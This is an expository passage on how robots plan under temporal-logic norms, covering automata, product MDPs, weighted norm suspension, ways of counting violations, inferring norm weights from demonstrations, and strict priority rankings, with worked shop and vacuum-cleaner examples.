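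Each binding also counts only once, however often or for however long the agent breaks the norm. Under ⟨p⟩.G ¬bump(p), a robot that bumps into one person five times commits one violation, while a robot that bumps into two people once each commits two. Recurring duties such as paying rent raise the same problem, which can be handled by treating each month as an object. Under ⟨m⟩.F paid(m), each month the tenant never pays for counts as one violation. When a preference concerns the conditions for performing an action, Gerevini and Long count every occurrence of the action that violates it.

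Counting violations sometimes rewards partial compliance that has no value. A robot sent to buy cake ingredients may find that the shop has no eggs. Under a costly variable, buying the flour and sugar still reduces the violation cost, although they may be useless to the user without the eggs. "For all" is the better choice here because it gives the robot no reason to buy only part of the list.

The difference between the two kinds of variable disappears when the robot describes its norms in English. When asked for its rules, it says that it must "leave the store while holding everything", which is the ∀ version. Kasenberg and colleagues considered using "as little as possible" to express costly variables, but decided that it would make the sentences needlessly complex. Their companion paper on dialogue describes a grammar for norms that users give the robot by speech, which has "for all"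 and "there exists" but no costly variables. Under that grammar, a user who repeated the robot's rule back to it would give it a norm under which bringing one item is no better than bringing none.

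## How does an agent plan to satisfy its norms?

An LTL formula is true or false of a whole trajectory, but an agent has to choose one action at a time. A planner therefore translates each formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the trajectory step by step and keeps track of what has happened so far that matters to the norm. The planner then searches over combined states, each consisting of the environment's state and the current state of every automaton. If a norm contains variables, the planner replaces them with objects before translating the formula.

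### From formula to automaton

An automaton has a finite set of states, a start state, and a transition function δ. At each step it reads L(s), the set of facts true in the environment's state s, and moves from its current state q to δ(q, L(s)). Some of its states are accepting. When it reaches one, what it has read so far is enough to determine whether the norm is satisfied.

The automaton for the ban on theft, G ¬(outside ∧ holding ∧ ¬paid), needs only two states. It starts in "intact" and stays there until it reads a step at which the robot is outside with a watch it has not paid for. It then moves to "broken", its accepting state, and stays there because nothing the robot does later can undo the violation.

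Suppose a robot steals a watch, throws it away and goes back into the shop. The environment is now in the same state as when an honest robot first walks in, because in both cases the robot is inside, holds nothing and has paid for nothing. But the first robot has already broken the norm, so a second theft would not raise its violation cost, while the honest robot's first theft would. A policy that depends only on the environment's state must prescribe the same behavior for both robots.

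Whether an action is allowed can also depend on the past. In the examples so far, the state has recorded whether the robot has paid. If it recorded only whether the robot is paying at this moment, whether a robot standing in the shop with the watch may leave would depend on whether it had paid earlier. The norm would then be ¬(outside ∧ holding) W pay. Its automaton needs two states, "unpaid" and "paid", to determine whether the robot may leave with the watch, and a third to record a violation. The care robot that had to act on a person's most recent signal lacked this kind of memory.

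### The product of environment and automaton

A state of the product MDP is a pair (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state, or (s, q₁, …, qₙ) if there are n norms. The actions stay the same, and the transition function for one norm is:

T×((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = T(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

The environment changes state with its usual probabilities, and the automaton updates its state to match. Suppose the robot is holding the unpaid watch and the ban on theft is intact. If the robot tries to pay, it reaches the pair "holding and paid, intact" with probability 0.9 and stays in the current pair with probability 0.1. If it walks out instead, it reaches "outside with an unpaid watch, broken" with certainty.

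The next pair depends only on the current pair and the action, so any standard method for MDPs works on the product. To use the resulting policy in the original environment, Kasenberg and Scheutz's agent updates the automaton after every step and looks up the action for the current pair.

### Safe and co-safe norms

The ban on theft has a convenient property: whoever breaks it has done so by some particular step. Kupferman and Vardi (2001), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, give the general definitions. A bad prefix for a formula is a finite trajectory that no continuation can make satisfy the formula. A good prefix is one that satisfies the formula however it continues. Then:

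- A formula is safe if every infinite trajectory that violates it has a bad prefix.
- A formula is co-safe if every infinite trajectory that satisfies it has a good prefix.

The ban on theft is safe, and the fetching norm F(outside ∧ holding) is co-safe. A formula is safe exactly when its negation is co-safe, so the violation specification for a safe norm is always co-safe.

In their 2020 paper on explaining a planner's decisions, Kasenberg and colleagues cite Kupferman and Vardi but appear to swap the two definitions. They call a formula safe if every trajectory that satisfies it has a good prefix. The ban on theft would not be safe by that wording, because a robot that has not yet stolen could always steal at the next step. Their examples and automata follow the standard definitions, so the slip does not affect the planner.

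Some norms are neither safe nor co-safe. Under G(borrowed → F returned), a borrower who has kept a book for ten years may still return it, and one who has returned every book so far may keep the next. Adding a deadline makes this norm safe if the formula uses W, but not if it uses U. G(borrowed → (¬due U returned)) is not safe, because the borrower also breaks it if the due date never comes and he never returns the book. With W, he can break the norm only by reaching the due date without having returned the book, so the formula is safe.

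A designer can often tell from a formula's form whether it is safe or co-safe. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) gives a sufficient test, which applies once the formula is rewritten so that every ¬ stands directly in front of a basic fact. The rewritten formula is safe if it contains neither F nor U, and co-safe if it contains neither G nor W.

Kupferman and Vardi show that an automaton that recognises every bad prefix of a safe formula may be doubly exponential in the formula's length. For the formulas people naturally write, they build a smaller automaton, at most exponential, that recognises at least one bad prefix of every violation. But it may detect some violations late, so a planner with finite trajectories could miss a violation at the last step.

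### Planning in a shop with one item

Kasenberg and colleagues give each norm a satisfaction level, which depends on the state q of its automaton:

- Sat(φ, q) = 1 if φ is co-safe and q is accepting (the agent has met the norm).
- Sat(φ, q) = −1 if φ is safe and q is accepting (the agent has broken the norm).
- Sat(φ, q) = 0 otherwise.

The reward for a step is the change in this level. For the ban on theft, the robot receives −1 at the step when it first steals and 0 at every other step. For the fetching norm, it receives 1 when it leaves with the item. The intermediate levels cancel over a whole trajectory, so the total reward is the final level minus the initial one. An agent therefore cannot gain by prolonging its run, as it could if every compliant step earned a reward.

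Each norm has its own reward, so the planner works with a list of totals, one per norm. In the one-item shop, this list is (theft, fetching). The ban on theft has higher priority, so the planner compares the theft totals first, and the fetching totals only if the theft totals are tied.

Value iteration computes V(x), the best total the agent can still obtain from each product state x. It starts with zeros everywhere and repeatedly applies

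Vₖ₊₁(x) = the best, over all actions a, of Σ T×(x, a, x′) · [R(x, a, x′) + Vₖ(x′)]

where R is the reward and the sum runs over the possible next states x′. Suppose the robot can afford the item and paying always works. Inside the shop both automata are still in their start states, so the table lists only the environment's part of each product state:

| State | After sweep 1 | After sweep 2 | After sweep 3 |
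|---|---|---|---|
| Item on the shelf, unpaid | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Holding the item, unpaid | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Holding the item, paid | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

In the first sweep, leaving yields (0, 1) for a robot that has paid. A robot holding the unpaid item could leave for (−1, 1), but buying yields (0, 0), which is better because it involves no theft. The second sweep adds what the robot can do after buying, which raises the value of holding the unpaid item to (0, 1). The third sweep gives the starting state the same value. The robot therefore picks up the item, buys it and leaves. If it cannot afford the item, its best total is (0, 0), and it leaves without the item.

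Some actions are still tied once the values converge. A robot holding the unpaid item could put it back and still expect (0, 1), because it could pick it up again later. If it always broke the tie by putting the item back, it would never leave. A small penalty for each action, ranked below all the norms, removes such ties.

When outcomes are random, the entries become expected levels. If the card reader works nine times out of ten, the fetching entry for "holding the item, unpaid" goes from 0 to 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999. It approaches 1 because the robot can keep trying.

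### Norms that no finite trajectory settles

The 2020 planner accepts only safe and co-safe formulas. Kasenberg and colleagues do not expect this to rule out much, since they mainly consider finite trajectories. A cleaning robot that runs indefinitely may need a norm such as GF clean, which requires the room to be clean again and again. No finite trajectory can show whether the robot has met this norm.

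Kasenberg and Scheutz's earlier planner uses Rabin automata to handle full LTL. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of sets of states (Fin, Inf). It accepts an infinite run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the states in Fin only finitely often and visits Inf infinitely often. "Return what you borrow" needs two states, "clear" and "owing", and one pair in which Fin is empty and Inf contains only "clear". If a borrower keeps a book forever, the run stays in "owing" from some point on, so the automaton rejects it.

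The planner then looks for end components of the product. An end component is a set of product states, with some permitted actions in each, such that an agent using only those actions never leaves the set and can reach any state in it from any other. If the agent keeps choosing every permitted action with some probability, it visits every state in the set infinitely often. An end component is accepting if, for some pair, it contains no state from Fin and at least one from Inf. An agent that reaches one can be sure of satisfying the norm.

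Take a borrower with one book out who will never borrow another. At each step he can wait or take the book back, and on the way he loses it with probability 0.05. Waiting forever is possible in each of three product states:

- "book at home, owing"
- "book lost, owing"
- "book returned, clear"

Each forms an end component, but only the last is accepting. The highest probability of satisfying the norm is therefore the highest probability of reaching that state, which is 0.95. In larger problems, Kasenberg and Scheutz compute this probability by linear programming. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) calls the same reduction, from satisfying a formula to reaching a set of goal states, the conventional method for MDPs.

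Newer work often replaces Rabin automata with limit-deterministic Büchi automata, as *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) does. These have a single set of accepting states, which a run must visit infinitely often, but they may jump between states without reading a step. Neither type of automaton helps when the norms conflict and the probability of satisfying them all is zero. Kasenberg and Scheutz handle that case by letting the agent suspend norms and penalizing it for doing so.

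### How the product grows

The number of product states is at most the number of environment states multiplied by the number of states in each automaton:

|S×| ≤ |S| · |Q₁| · … · |Qₙ|

For an environment with 1,000 states, this gives:

| Norms | Two states per automaton | Three states per automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 243,000 |
| 10 | about 1 million | about 59 million |
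| 20 | about 1 billion | about 3.5 trillion |

These figures are upper limits, and a planner that builds only the states the agent can reach may need far fewer. The number of combinations grows when the agent can break or meet norms separately and carry on acting. In the shop, the robot settles the theft and fetching norms only by leaving, which ends the trajectory, so each environment state occurs with just one combination of automaton states, however many items the shop sells. But if a robot must not bump into any of ten people, it may have bumped into any subset of them while it still has work to do, so the planner has to distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

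### Compiling norms into an ordinary planning problem

A designer can also leave the planner unchanged and put the necessary memory into the description of the environment. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) does this for norms with deadlines. Its agent plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp 18. The agent incurs a penalty of 5 for building a shelter within 3 time units of detecting a shock, and 10 for failing to stop the water supply within 2 units of detecting poison.

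When the agent detects poison, the program adds a temporary fact that the agent must stop the water before a certain time. If detection finishes at time 6, the deadline is 8, and the agent has to act at time 6 or 7. The program removes the fact when the agent complies or the deadline arrives. If the deadline arrives first, it also records a violation. Every detection creates a new fact, so the program can count repeated violations of the same norm separately.

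A general-purpose logic solver then searches for the plan with the highest total value of goals achieved minus penalties for violations. Suppose the agent can set up the camp only by building the shelter too early, which violates a norm. Completing both the hospital and the camp scores 25 + 18 − 5 = 38, while the hospital alone scores 25, so the agent breaks the norm. Shams and colleagues prove that the solver's answers correspond exactly to the plans their definitions allow, but the user must find a suitable maximum plan length by experiment.

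Claßen and Delgrande, in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, compile conditional obligations into the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about sequences of actions. They add a number that starts at 0 and rises with each bad action, and an ordinary planner minimises it. One of their examples has three rules: you ought to help your neighbours, you ought to tell them first if you are going to help, and you ought not to tell them if you are not. The compiled theory includes a fact, Did[tell], that is true if the previous action was telling. The next action then adds:

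- 0 if the agent told them and now helps.
- 1 if the agent did not tell them.
- 2 if the agent told them and now does something else.

Did[tell] serves the same purpose as a two-state automaton. The scores are coarse, since an agent that helps unannounced scores as badly as one that says nothing and stays at home. Claßen and Delgrande guarantee a correct translation when the rules refer only to actions and how the agent performs them. The guarantee doesn't cover "If it rains, close the windows" because rain is a changing fact about the world. Their temporal rules also relate an action only to the next one.

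### Do norm-guided agents reduce to planners?

Pardo and Straßer (2024), in *The Goal after Tomorrow*, argue that in the most interesting cases, norms can't be compiled into a longer problem description for an ordinary planner. In their main example, you want to meet a friend at a party, and anyone at a party ought to bring snacks. Once you arrive, the snack shops are closed. An agent that derives its goals from the current situation starts with only one goal, to meet the friend, so it may go straight to the party. The obligation to have snacks then comes into force when it is too late to buy any.

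Pardo and Straßer's remedy is for the agent to simulate a plan before carrying it out, work out which new goals would arise, and revise the plan. The agent then buys snacks before going to the party. They also show how to compile the example into an ordinary planning problem. Being at the party makes the new fact "needs snacks" true, and the plan can finish only if the agent has snacks or doesn't need them.

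Their general version adds a finishing action for every combination of norms that might apply, so ten norms require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such actions. It reproduces only two of their six planning methods, one that solves relatively few problems and one that searches without regard to the agent's current goals. They prove it correct only for a simple logic in which a norm produces a goal whenever its condition is true, and they think it is unlikely to extend to logics that resolve intricate norm conflicts.

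The number of finishing actions is weak evidence for Pardo and Straßer's conclusion. They prove that, in the simple logic, a final state is acceptable exactly when, for every norm, the condition is false or the requirement is true. A planner that accepts "or" in its goals could use that statement directly, with one clause for each norm. Conflicts are a more serious difficulty, because the planner would have to reproduce the reasoning that decides which norms produce goals. Even so, the goals in their system depend only on the current state, so in a finite world a programmer could list all the acceptable final states. Pardo and Straßer therefore claim only that the reduction brings no significant saving in complexity.

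A planner using the product construction would handle the party example without any special method. The norm is G(party → snacks), and value iteration accounts for the later violation before the agent sets out. Pardo and Straßer grant that planners with temporal goals can solve the example but object that nobody has explored how to derive such goals from norms. The derivation is easy for a single conditional norm. When several norms conflict, someone still has to supply the weights, priorities or rules of inference that determine which violations the planner should accept.

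## What happens when norms conflict and each has a weight?

When norms conflict, every policy has probability zero of satisfying them all, so a planner needs another way to compare policies. Kasenberg and Scheutz let the agent suspend a norm temporarily in exchange for a penalty. Each norm becomes a pair ⟨w, φ⟩, where φ is an LTL formula and the weight w is a positive number that the designer chooses. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected penalty.

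### Keeping and suspending norms

At every step, the agent takes an ordinary action and also decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it keeps a norm, the norm's automaton reads the step and moves as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it is, as though the step had never happened, and the agent pays the norm's weight. Later payments count for less. A payment at step t shrinks by a factor of γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. The violation cost of a trajectory is therefore:

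cost = Σₜ γᵗ · (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

Suppose the norm G clean has weight 1, γ is 0.99, and the room is dirty only at steps 1 and 2. The agent suspends the norm at those two steps, so the automaton never reads a dirty room. The cost is 0.99 + 0.9801 = 1.9701.

*Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) defines the same cost without automata. For a single norm, it is the smallest discounted number of steps one must delete from the trajectory for the rest to satisfy the formula.

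The step whose deletion carries the lowest penalty may differ from the step where the harm occurs. A borrower who never returns a book violates G(borrowed → F returned). If "borrowed" is true only at the step when he takes the book out, deleting that one step makes the formula true. The penalty for keeping the book forever is therefore no greater than the penalty for a single dirty step at the same weight.

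When the borrower takes the book out, he cannot know that he will later lose it. Kasenberg and Scheutz's agent therefore reconsiders its past decisions to keep or suspend norms after each step. It lists the automaton states that its history allows, adds each state's past penalty to its expected future penalty, and continues from the state with the lowest total. Once the book is lost, the agent treats the norm as suspended from the moment of borrowing.

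The extra decisions make planning harder. With n norms, each ordinary action has 2ⁿ versions, one for each combination of norms kept and suspended, so four norms turn one action into 16.

### A vacuum cleaner with four norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the planner on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with up to four norms:

- Keep all rooms clean (weight 1).
- Do not talk to people while they are speaking (weight 5).
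- Do not get damaged (weight 200).
- Do not injure people or let them come to harm (weight 40,000).

There are two rooms. At each step, a person moves to the other room with probability 0.125 and, in the first three scenarios, makes a mess with probability 0.2. The discount factor is 0.99.

In the first scenario, the robot has only the cleaning norm, which it cannot satisfy completely. It cleans for as long as it can and then suspends the norm while it recharges, since a flat battery would force it to suspend the norm forever.

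The other three scenarios involve conflicts:

| Situation | What the robot does | Cost | Alternative | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot evaporates in three steps | Waits | 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 | Vacuums the puddle | 200 |
| Broken glass, and the robot cannot warn the person | Vacuums the glass | 200 | Leaves the glass for one step | 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001 |
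| Broken glass, and the robot can warn the person | Gives a warning and leaves the glass | 103.96 | Vacuums the glass | 200 |

In the last scenario, the person may be on the phone. The robot needs one step to reach them, and with probability 0.8 the call is still going on when it arrives. The expected cost of interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The robot then leaves the glass on the floor forever, which costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

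Kasenberg and Scheutz describe this as a proof of concept, and they set the weights by hand. The scenarios show that the planner produces sensible behaviour given sensible weights, but not where such weights come from. Some of the planner's choices depend on these weights. If the robot's own safety had a weight of 100 instead of 200, the planner would rank vacuuming up the glass above giving a warning and leaving it.

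### How discounting changes the outcome

The choice in the last scenario also depends on γ. Kasenberg and Scheutz do not report the following figures, which are calculated from their published weights. If γ is 0.999, the penalty for neglecting the floor forever is 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000 instead of 100. The total penalty for giving a warning and leaving the glass is then about 1,004, while the penalty for vacuuming it is still 200. The robot would therefore damage itself to clean the floor, although all four weights are unchanged. Its choice switches at a γ of about 0.995.

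Suppose the robot has already warned the person and is deciding whether to vacuum now or one step later. Waiting adds a penalty of 1 for another step with a dirty floor. But when the discount factor γ is 0.99, waiting also reduces the penalty for the damage from 200 to 198, so the total penalty falls by 1. The same is true at every later step, so the robot never vacuums. When γ is 0.999, waiting reduces the penalty for the damage by only 0.2, so the robot vacuums at once.

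Discounting can also give a serious harm little weight if it is far enough away. With γ at 0.99, an injury that is certain to happen in 528 steps has a discounted weight of 40,000 × 0.99⁵²⁸, or about 198. If the robot could prevent it only by damaging itself now, which has a weight of 200, it would let the injury happen.

Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. They use discounting because an agent that violates a norm again and again would otherwise have an infinite cost, and the planner could not compare two such policies. They consider two alternatives:

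- **A fixed horizon.** The planner adds up costs without discounting but ignores everything after a certain step. Kasenberg and Scheutz note that this is similarly short-sighted. In the last scenario, leaving the glass would cost about 4 plus the number of steps, so the robot would leave it if the horizon were shorter than 196 steps and vacuum it if the horizon were longer.
- **The average cost per step.** Over an infinite trajectory, any violation that ends has no effect on the average. A robot that minimised this average would have no reason to avoid damaging itself once, or to prevent a single brief injury.

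They suggest that some combination might work better, but leave this to future work.

### Goals that suspension cannot repair

All four of the vacuum cleaner's norms require something to hold at every step, so the robot can always repair a violation by deleting the bad steps. The shop robot's fetching norm, F(outside ∧ holding), requires the robot to be outside with the watch at some step. If it leaves without the watch, deleting steps cannot create such a step. Kasenberg and Scheutz give every dead end of this kind the maximum cost, that of suspending all the norms forever.

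Oddly, this means that a robot that cannot afford the watch always incurs a lower penalty by stealing it and keeping it forever than by leaving without it, however large the weight on theft. The penalty for leaving without it is (w_theft + w_fetch)/(1 − γ) from then on. The penalty for stealing it is only w_theft/(1 − γ), because the robot has met the fetching norm. This too is a calculation from the definitions, and the vacuum-cleaning scenarios could not have shown it.

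The 2020 planner by Kasenberg and colleagues avoids this problem. It counts the weight of each violated norm only once, whether the robot breaks a prohibition or fails to reach a goal, and it does not discount. If the two norms have the same priority, the robot steals the watch only if the norm to fetch it has a larger weight than the norm against theft. Likewise, the robot violates two norms to satisfy a third only if the third has a larger weight than the other two combined.

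But if the penalty for violating a norm applies only once, G clean gives the robot in the first vacuum-cleaning scenario no further reason to clean once the person makes a mess. The mess immediately puts the robot in violation, and cleaning up cannot undo that.

### What counts as one violation

*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) gives a robot a reward for each formula it satisfies and looks for the trajectory with the highest total. Partial compliance with a formula earns no reward, so a robot with the norm G clean would have the same problem as under the 2020 planner.

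In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013) measure duration instead. They calculate the least time that must be removed from a car's trajectory for the rest to satisfy a rule, and multiply it by the rule's weight. A car that moves into the left lane to pass an obstacle is therefore penalized for the time it spends there. Unlike Kasenberg and Scheutz, they require the car to reach its destination whatever rules it breaks, so they don't have to account for an unmet goal.

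The difference between these ways of counting is easiest to see with one norm. Imagine a delivery robot that must not block fire exits and has three possible routes:

| What the planner counts | Blocks one exit for 10 steps | Blocks three exits for 1 step each | Blocks one exit five times, for 1 step each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken norms | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exits affected | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Separate occasions | 1 | 3 | 5 |
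| Time steps, without discounting | 10 | 3 | 5 |

A planner that counts time steps chooses the second route, and one that counts occasions chooses the first. For a planner that counts exits, as the 2020 planner does when the norm has a costly variable, the first and third routes tie. Changing the norm's weight cannot change these results, because the weight multiplies all three routes' counts by the same number.

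No single way of counting violations suits every norm. A blocked exit becomes more dangerous the longer it stays blocked, but when people are injured, the number hurt usually matters more than how many time steps they stay injured. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that their method assumes the badness of a violation depends mainly on its duration, and that this is probably false of real moral norms. They believe their approach could work with other measures.

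An alternative to deleting a step is to replace it and apply a penalty. *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications* (2021) defines both options. Deleting a step has a fixed penalty, but the penalty for replacing one depends on both the original step and its replacement. A designer could set a small penalty for a robot that brings tea instead of coffee and a much larger one if it brings bleach. Replacement also works for unmet goals. If the shop robot leaves without the watch, the planner can replace one step with "outside and holding the watch" and penalize that replacement.

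Another option is to measure how badly the agent breaks a norm. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a logic whose formulas can refer to quantities such as speed and distance. Each trajectory has a margin, called its robustness, which is negative if the trajectory violates the formula. The planner bases the penalty on the negative part. With a speed limit of 50, a car travelling at 53 has a margin of −3 and one at 80 has a margin of −30, whereas counting time steps would treat the two speeds alike.

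### Inferring weights from behaviour

Setting weights by hand is difficult. Neufeld and colleagues report that tuning by trial and error made it harder for their earlier learning agents to enforce norms of different ranks. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz try to infer the weights from an agent's behaviour when its norms conflict. Their program receives a list of norms and some trajectories, and proceeds as follows:

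1. It runs each trajectory through the norms' automata to find the product state at every step.
2. It assumes that every action the demonstrator took in a product state is permissible there. The "observed policy" gives all these actions equal probability.
3. For a trial set of weights, it calculates the expected violation cost of each action. It then forms a second policy that takes each action with probability proportional to exp(−β · cost), so that cheaper actions are more likely. The larger β is, the more strongly this policy favours the cheapest action.
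4. It compares the two policies and adjusts the weights to bring the second closer to the first.

The comparison uses relative entropy, Σₐ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a)), where P(a) is the probability of action a under the observed policy and Q(a) is its probability under the second policy. It is zero when the two policies agree. The weights must add up to 1, since multiplying them all by the same number would not change the agent's behaviour.

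The test used a grid of nine cells. The agent starts in the bottom-left cell and should spend as much time as possible in the top-left "good" cell, but the "bad" cell lies between them. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8. The agent's route depends on the ratio of the weight on avoiding the bad cell to the weight on being in the good one. Kasenberg and Scheutz chose one pair of weights for each route and generated ten demonstrations of ten steps. They also gave the program two false norms, to avoid the good cell and to stay in the bad one.

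| Best route | Ratios that lead to it | True ratio | Inferred ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the bad cell | Below 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Through the centre | 1.82 to 9.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Along the right-hand side | 9.5 to 14 | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| Ignore the good cell | Above 14 | 15.7 | No weight on the good cell |

For the first three routes, the inferred weights reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly. In the fourth case, the program gave some weight to the false norm about avoiding the good cell, and the resulting policy was wrong in some states. Kasenberg and Scheutz think β may have been too small.

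The program can match the demonstrator's behaviour while inferring different weights. In the first case, the demonstrator gave both norms the same weight, but the program inferred that being in the good cell mattered twice as much. Both sets of weights lead to the same route on this grid, but they would lead to different routes in a building where the best route changed at a ratio of 0.7. Kasenberg and Scheutz say that more varied demonstrations would give more accurate weights, and suggest that an agent could invent new dilemmas and ask a person to resolve them.

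The test was also easier than learning from people would be. The demonstrations came from Kasenberg and Scheutz's own planner, which measured violations by duration, as the program assumed. People might measure them some other way. They also make mistakes, and the program treats anything the demonstrator did even once as permissible.

The program also needs a list of candidate norms. Kasenberg describes a separate algorithm that looks for a simple formula that the demonstrator violates less than an agent acting at random would. He plans to combine the two methods so that an agent can learn several norms and their weights together. Learning the norms also introduces errors. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), an agent that watched others learned most of their norms within 300 steps, but in most cases it also learned many rules that the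 others were not following. An agent that gave weights to such rules would give up other goals to obey them.

More recent work on vehicles learns weights from people's preferences. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) multiplies the margin of each part of a formula by a weight. For a rule with two parts, the overall margin is the smaller of the two weighted margins. Suppose one trajectory has margins of 1 for distance and 4 for speed, and another has margins of 3 and 2. With equal weights, the overall margins are 1 and 2, so the second trajectory is better. With a weight of 5 for distance and 1 for speed, the overall margins are 4 and 2, so the first is better. Positive weights cannot make a negative margin positive, so no learned preference can make a violation count as compliance. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences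 via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) uses the same kind of logic for robots and Formula 1 racing.

However, people may not agree on a single set of weights. *ScenicRules* (2026) compared a ranked set of driving rules with human preferences between pairs of trajectories in 92 scenarios, and found that the rules and the preferences disagreed about 20 percent of the time. It attributes much of this to disagreement among the annotators, since the median annotator agreed with the group's preference only about 84 percent of the time. Even weights that always matched the group's preference would therefore go against a typical annotator's judgment in about one case in six.

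## What does a strict priority ordering change?

When norms have only weights, enough small violations can outweigh a large one. A designer may want to rule this out for some norms, so Kasenberg and colleagues gave each norm in their 2020 planner a priority as well as a weight. The planner uses weights only to trade off norms of the same priority. The agent will break any number of lower-priority norms rather than one of higher priority.

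To compare two options, the planner works out a separate total for each priority r:

Cᵣ = the sum of weight · violation cost over all norms with priority r

The planner first compares the options' totals at the highest priority. If they differ, it chooses the option with the lower total and ignores all lower priorities. If they are equal, it moves down one rank. This is called lexicographic comparison because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter, and by the second only when the first letters match.

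Take the shop where the robot can afford one of two items, and let t be the weight of each theft and f the weight of each missing item:

| What the robot does | Thefts | Items missing | Total with weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with nothing | 0 | 2 | 2f |
| Buys one item | 0 | 1 | f |
| Buys one item and steals the other | 1 | 0 | t |
| Steals both items | 2 | 0 | 2t |

If the theft ban ranks above the fetching norm, the robot buys one item and leaves the second behind, however large f is relative to t.

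With weights alone, only the last column matters, so the robot also steals the second item if t is smaller than f.

### When a large weight can replace a rank

In that shop, t only has to be slightly larger than f, however many items are on sale, because each theft brings the user just one more item. In other shops, a single theft can bring the user many more. Suppose the user wants 40 items and the robot can pay for all of them but can carry only two. The shop also sells a trolley, which the robot can't afford. Stealing the trolley would let the robot bring home 38 more items with one theft, so it will steal the trolley unless t is larger than 38f.

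More generally, suppose one important norm has weight W and competes with at most n lesser violations of weight w each. Breaking the important norm costs at least W, and keeping it costs at most n · w. The weight therefore works like a higher rank if

W > n · w

If the lesser norms have different weights, the higher norm's weight W must exceed their sum. With several ranks, the weights grow quickly, since each must exceed the total weight of all possible violations below it. If every rank allows up to ten violations, the weights 1, 11, 121 and 1,331 are large enough.

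Kasenberg and colleagues mention this substitution but give three reasons for keeping ranks. First, ranks are easier for the designer. Second, they preserve the distinction between norms that are merely more important and norms that should never be traded away. Third, a norm with a costly variable may apply to an unknown number of objects. For example, a weight of 39 on theft is enough to protect the trolley when the user wants 40 items, but not 60.

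When outcomes are uncertain, the differences in probability matter too. Suppose one plan lowers the probability of breaking the important norm by q but adds n lesser violations. The expected saving is W · q, so the condition becomes

W > n · w / q

If there are ten lesser violations of weight 1 and q is 0.00001, W must exceed one million, and halving q doubles the weight required. If q can be arbitrarily small, no single weight is large enough for every case. In a finite environment where every trajectory ends, the planner only has to compare a finite number of deterministic policies, so some weight always reproduces the ranking. But that weight depends on the environment's probabilities, and a small change in one of them can make the weight too low.

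If the robot vacuum cleaner from the previous section breaks its three lesser norms at every step forever, the total penalty is (1 + 5 + 200)/(1 − 0.99) = 20,600, which is less than the 40,000 for one immediate injury. So the injury norm behaves like a higher-ranked norm when the injury is certain and immediate. But a 0.5 percent chance of injury has an expected penalty of only 200, the same as certain damage to the robot, so the robot will not damage itself to remove a smaller risk.

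*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) uses rational choice theory to identify a condition under which no single reward can represent an agent's preferences and a ranked list of rewards is needed.

### Very small probabilities

A strict ranking avoids the need for enormous weights, but it also makes the agent act on any difference in probability, however small. Suppose a robot's highest-ranked norm forbids injuring people, and it has ten lesser norms about matters such as damaging property and keeping promises. It can choose between two plans:

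| Plan | Chance of an injury | Lesser norms broken |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000% | None |
| B | 0.999% | All ten, with certainty |

A strict ranking selects plan B. Over 100,000 runs, B leads to 999 injuries on average instead of 1,000, and to a million violations of the lesser norms. The robot would make the same choice even if B lowered the risk of injury by only one in a billion.

The ranking can also make lower norms almost irrelevant. Suppose the shop's payment system sometimes fails unnoticed, so a robot that pays for a watch has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving with unpaid goods. If the ban on theft ranks above the norm to fetch a watch, the robot will always leave with nothing, because that removes the risk entirely.

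Kasenberg and colleagues' planner is open to this objection because it compares expected satisfaction levels one rank at a time. The problem doesn't show up in their shop example because every action there has only one possible outcome. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that maximises the probability of reaching a target and only then minimises the expected number of steps. It would also choose a much longer route for a tiny gain in probability.

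Those who favour strict rankings usually argue from cases where the outcomes are certain. Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2017), in *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning*, point out that the law separates misdemeanours from felonies, and that under security classifications, revealing one document of a higher classification is worse than revealing any amount of lower-classified information. They call it an additive fallacy to suppose that enough minor violations must equal a serious one.

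But a person can accept this about outcomes without accepting plan B. They may believe that no number of late parcels is as bad as a death and still allow delivery vans on the road, although each trip carries a small risk of killing someone. The planner chooses plan B because it applies the ranking to expected values.

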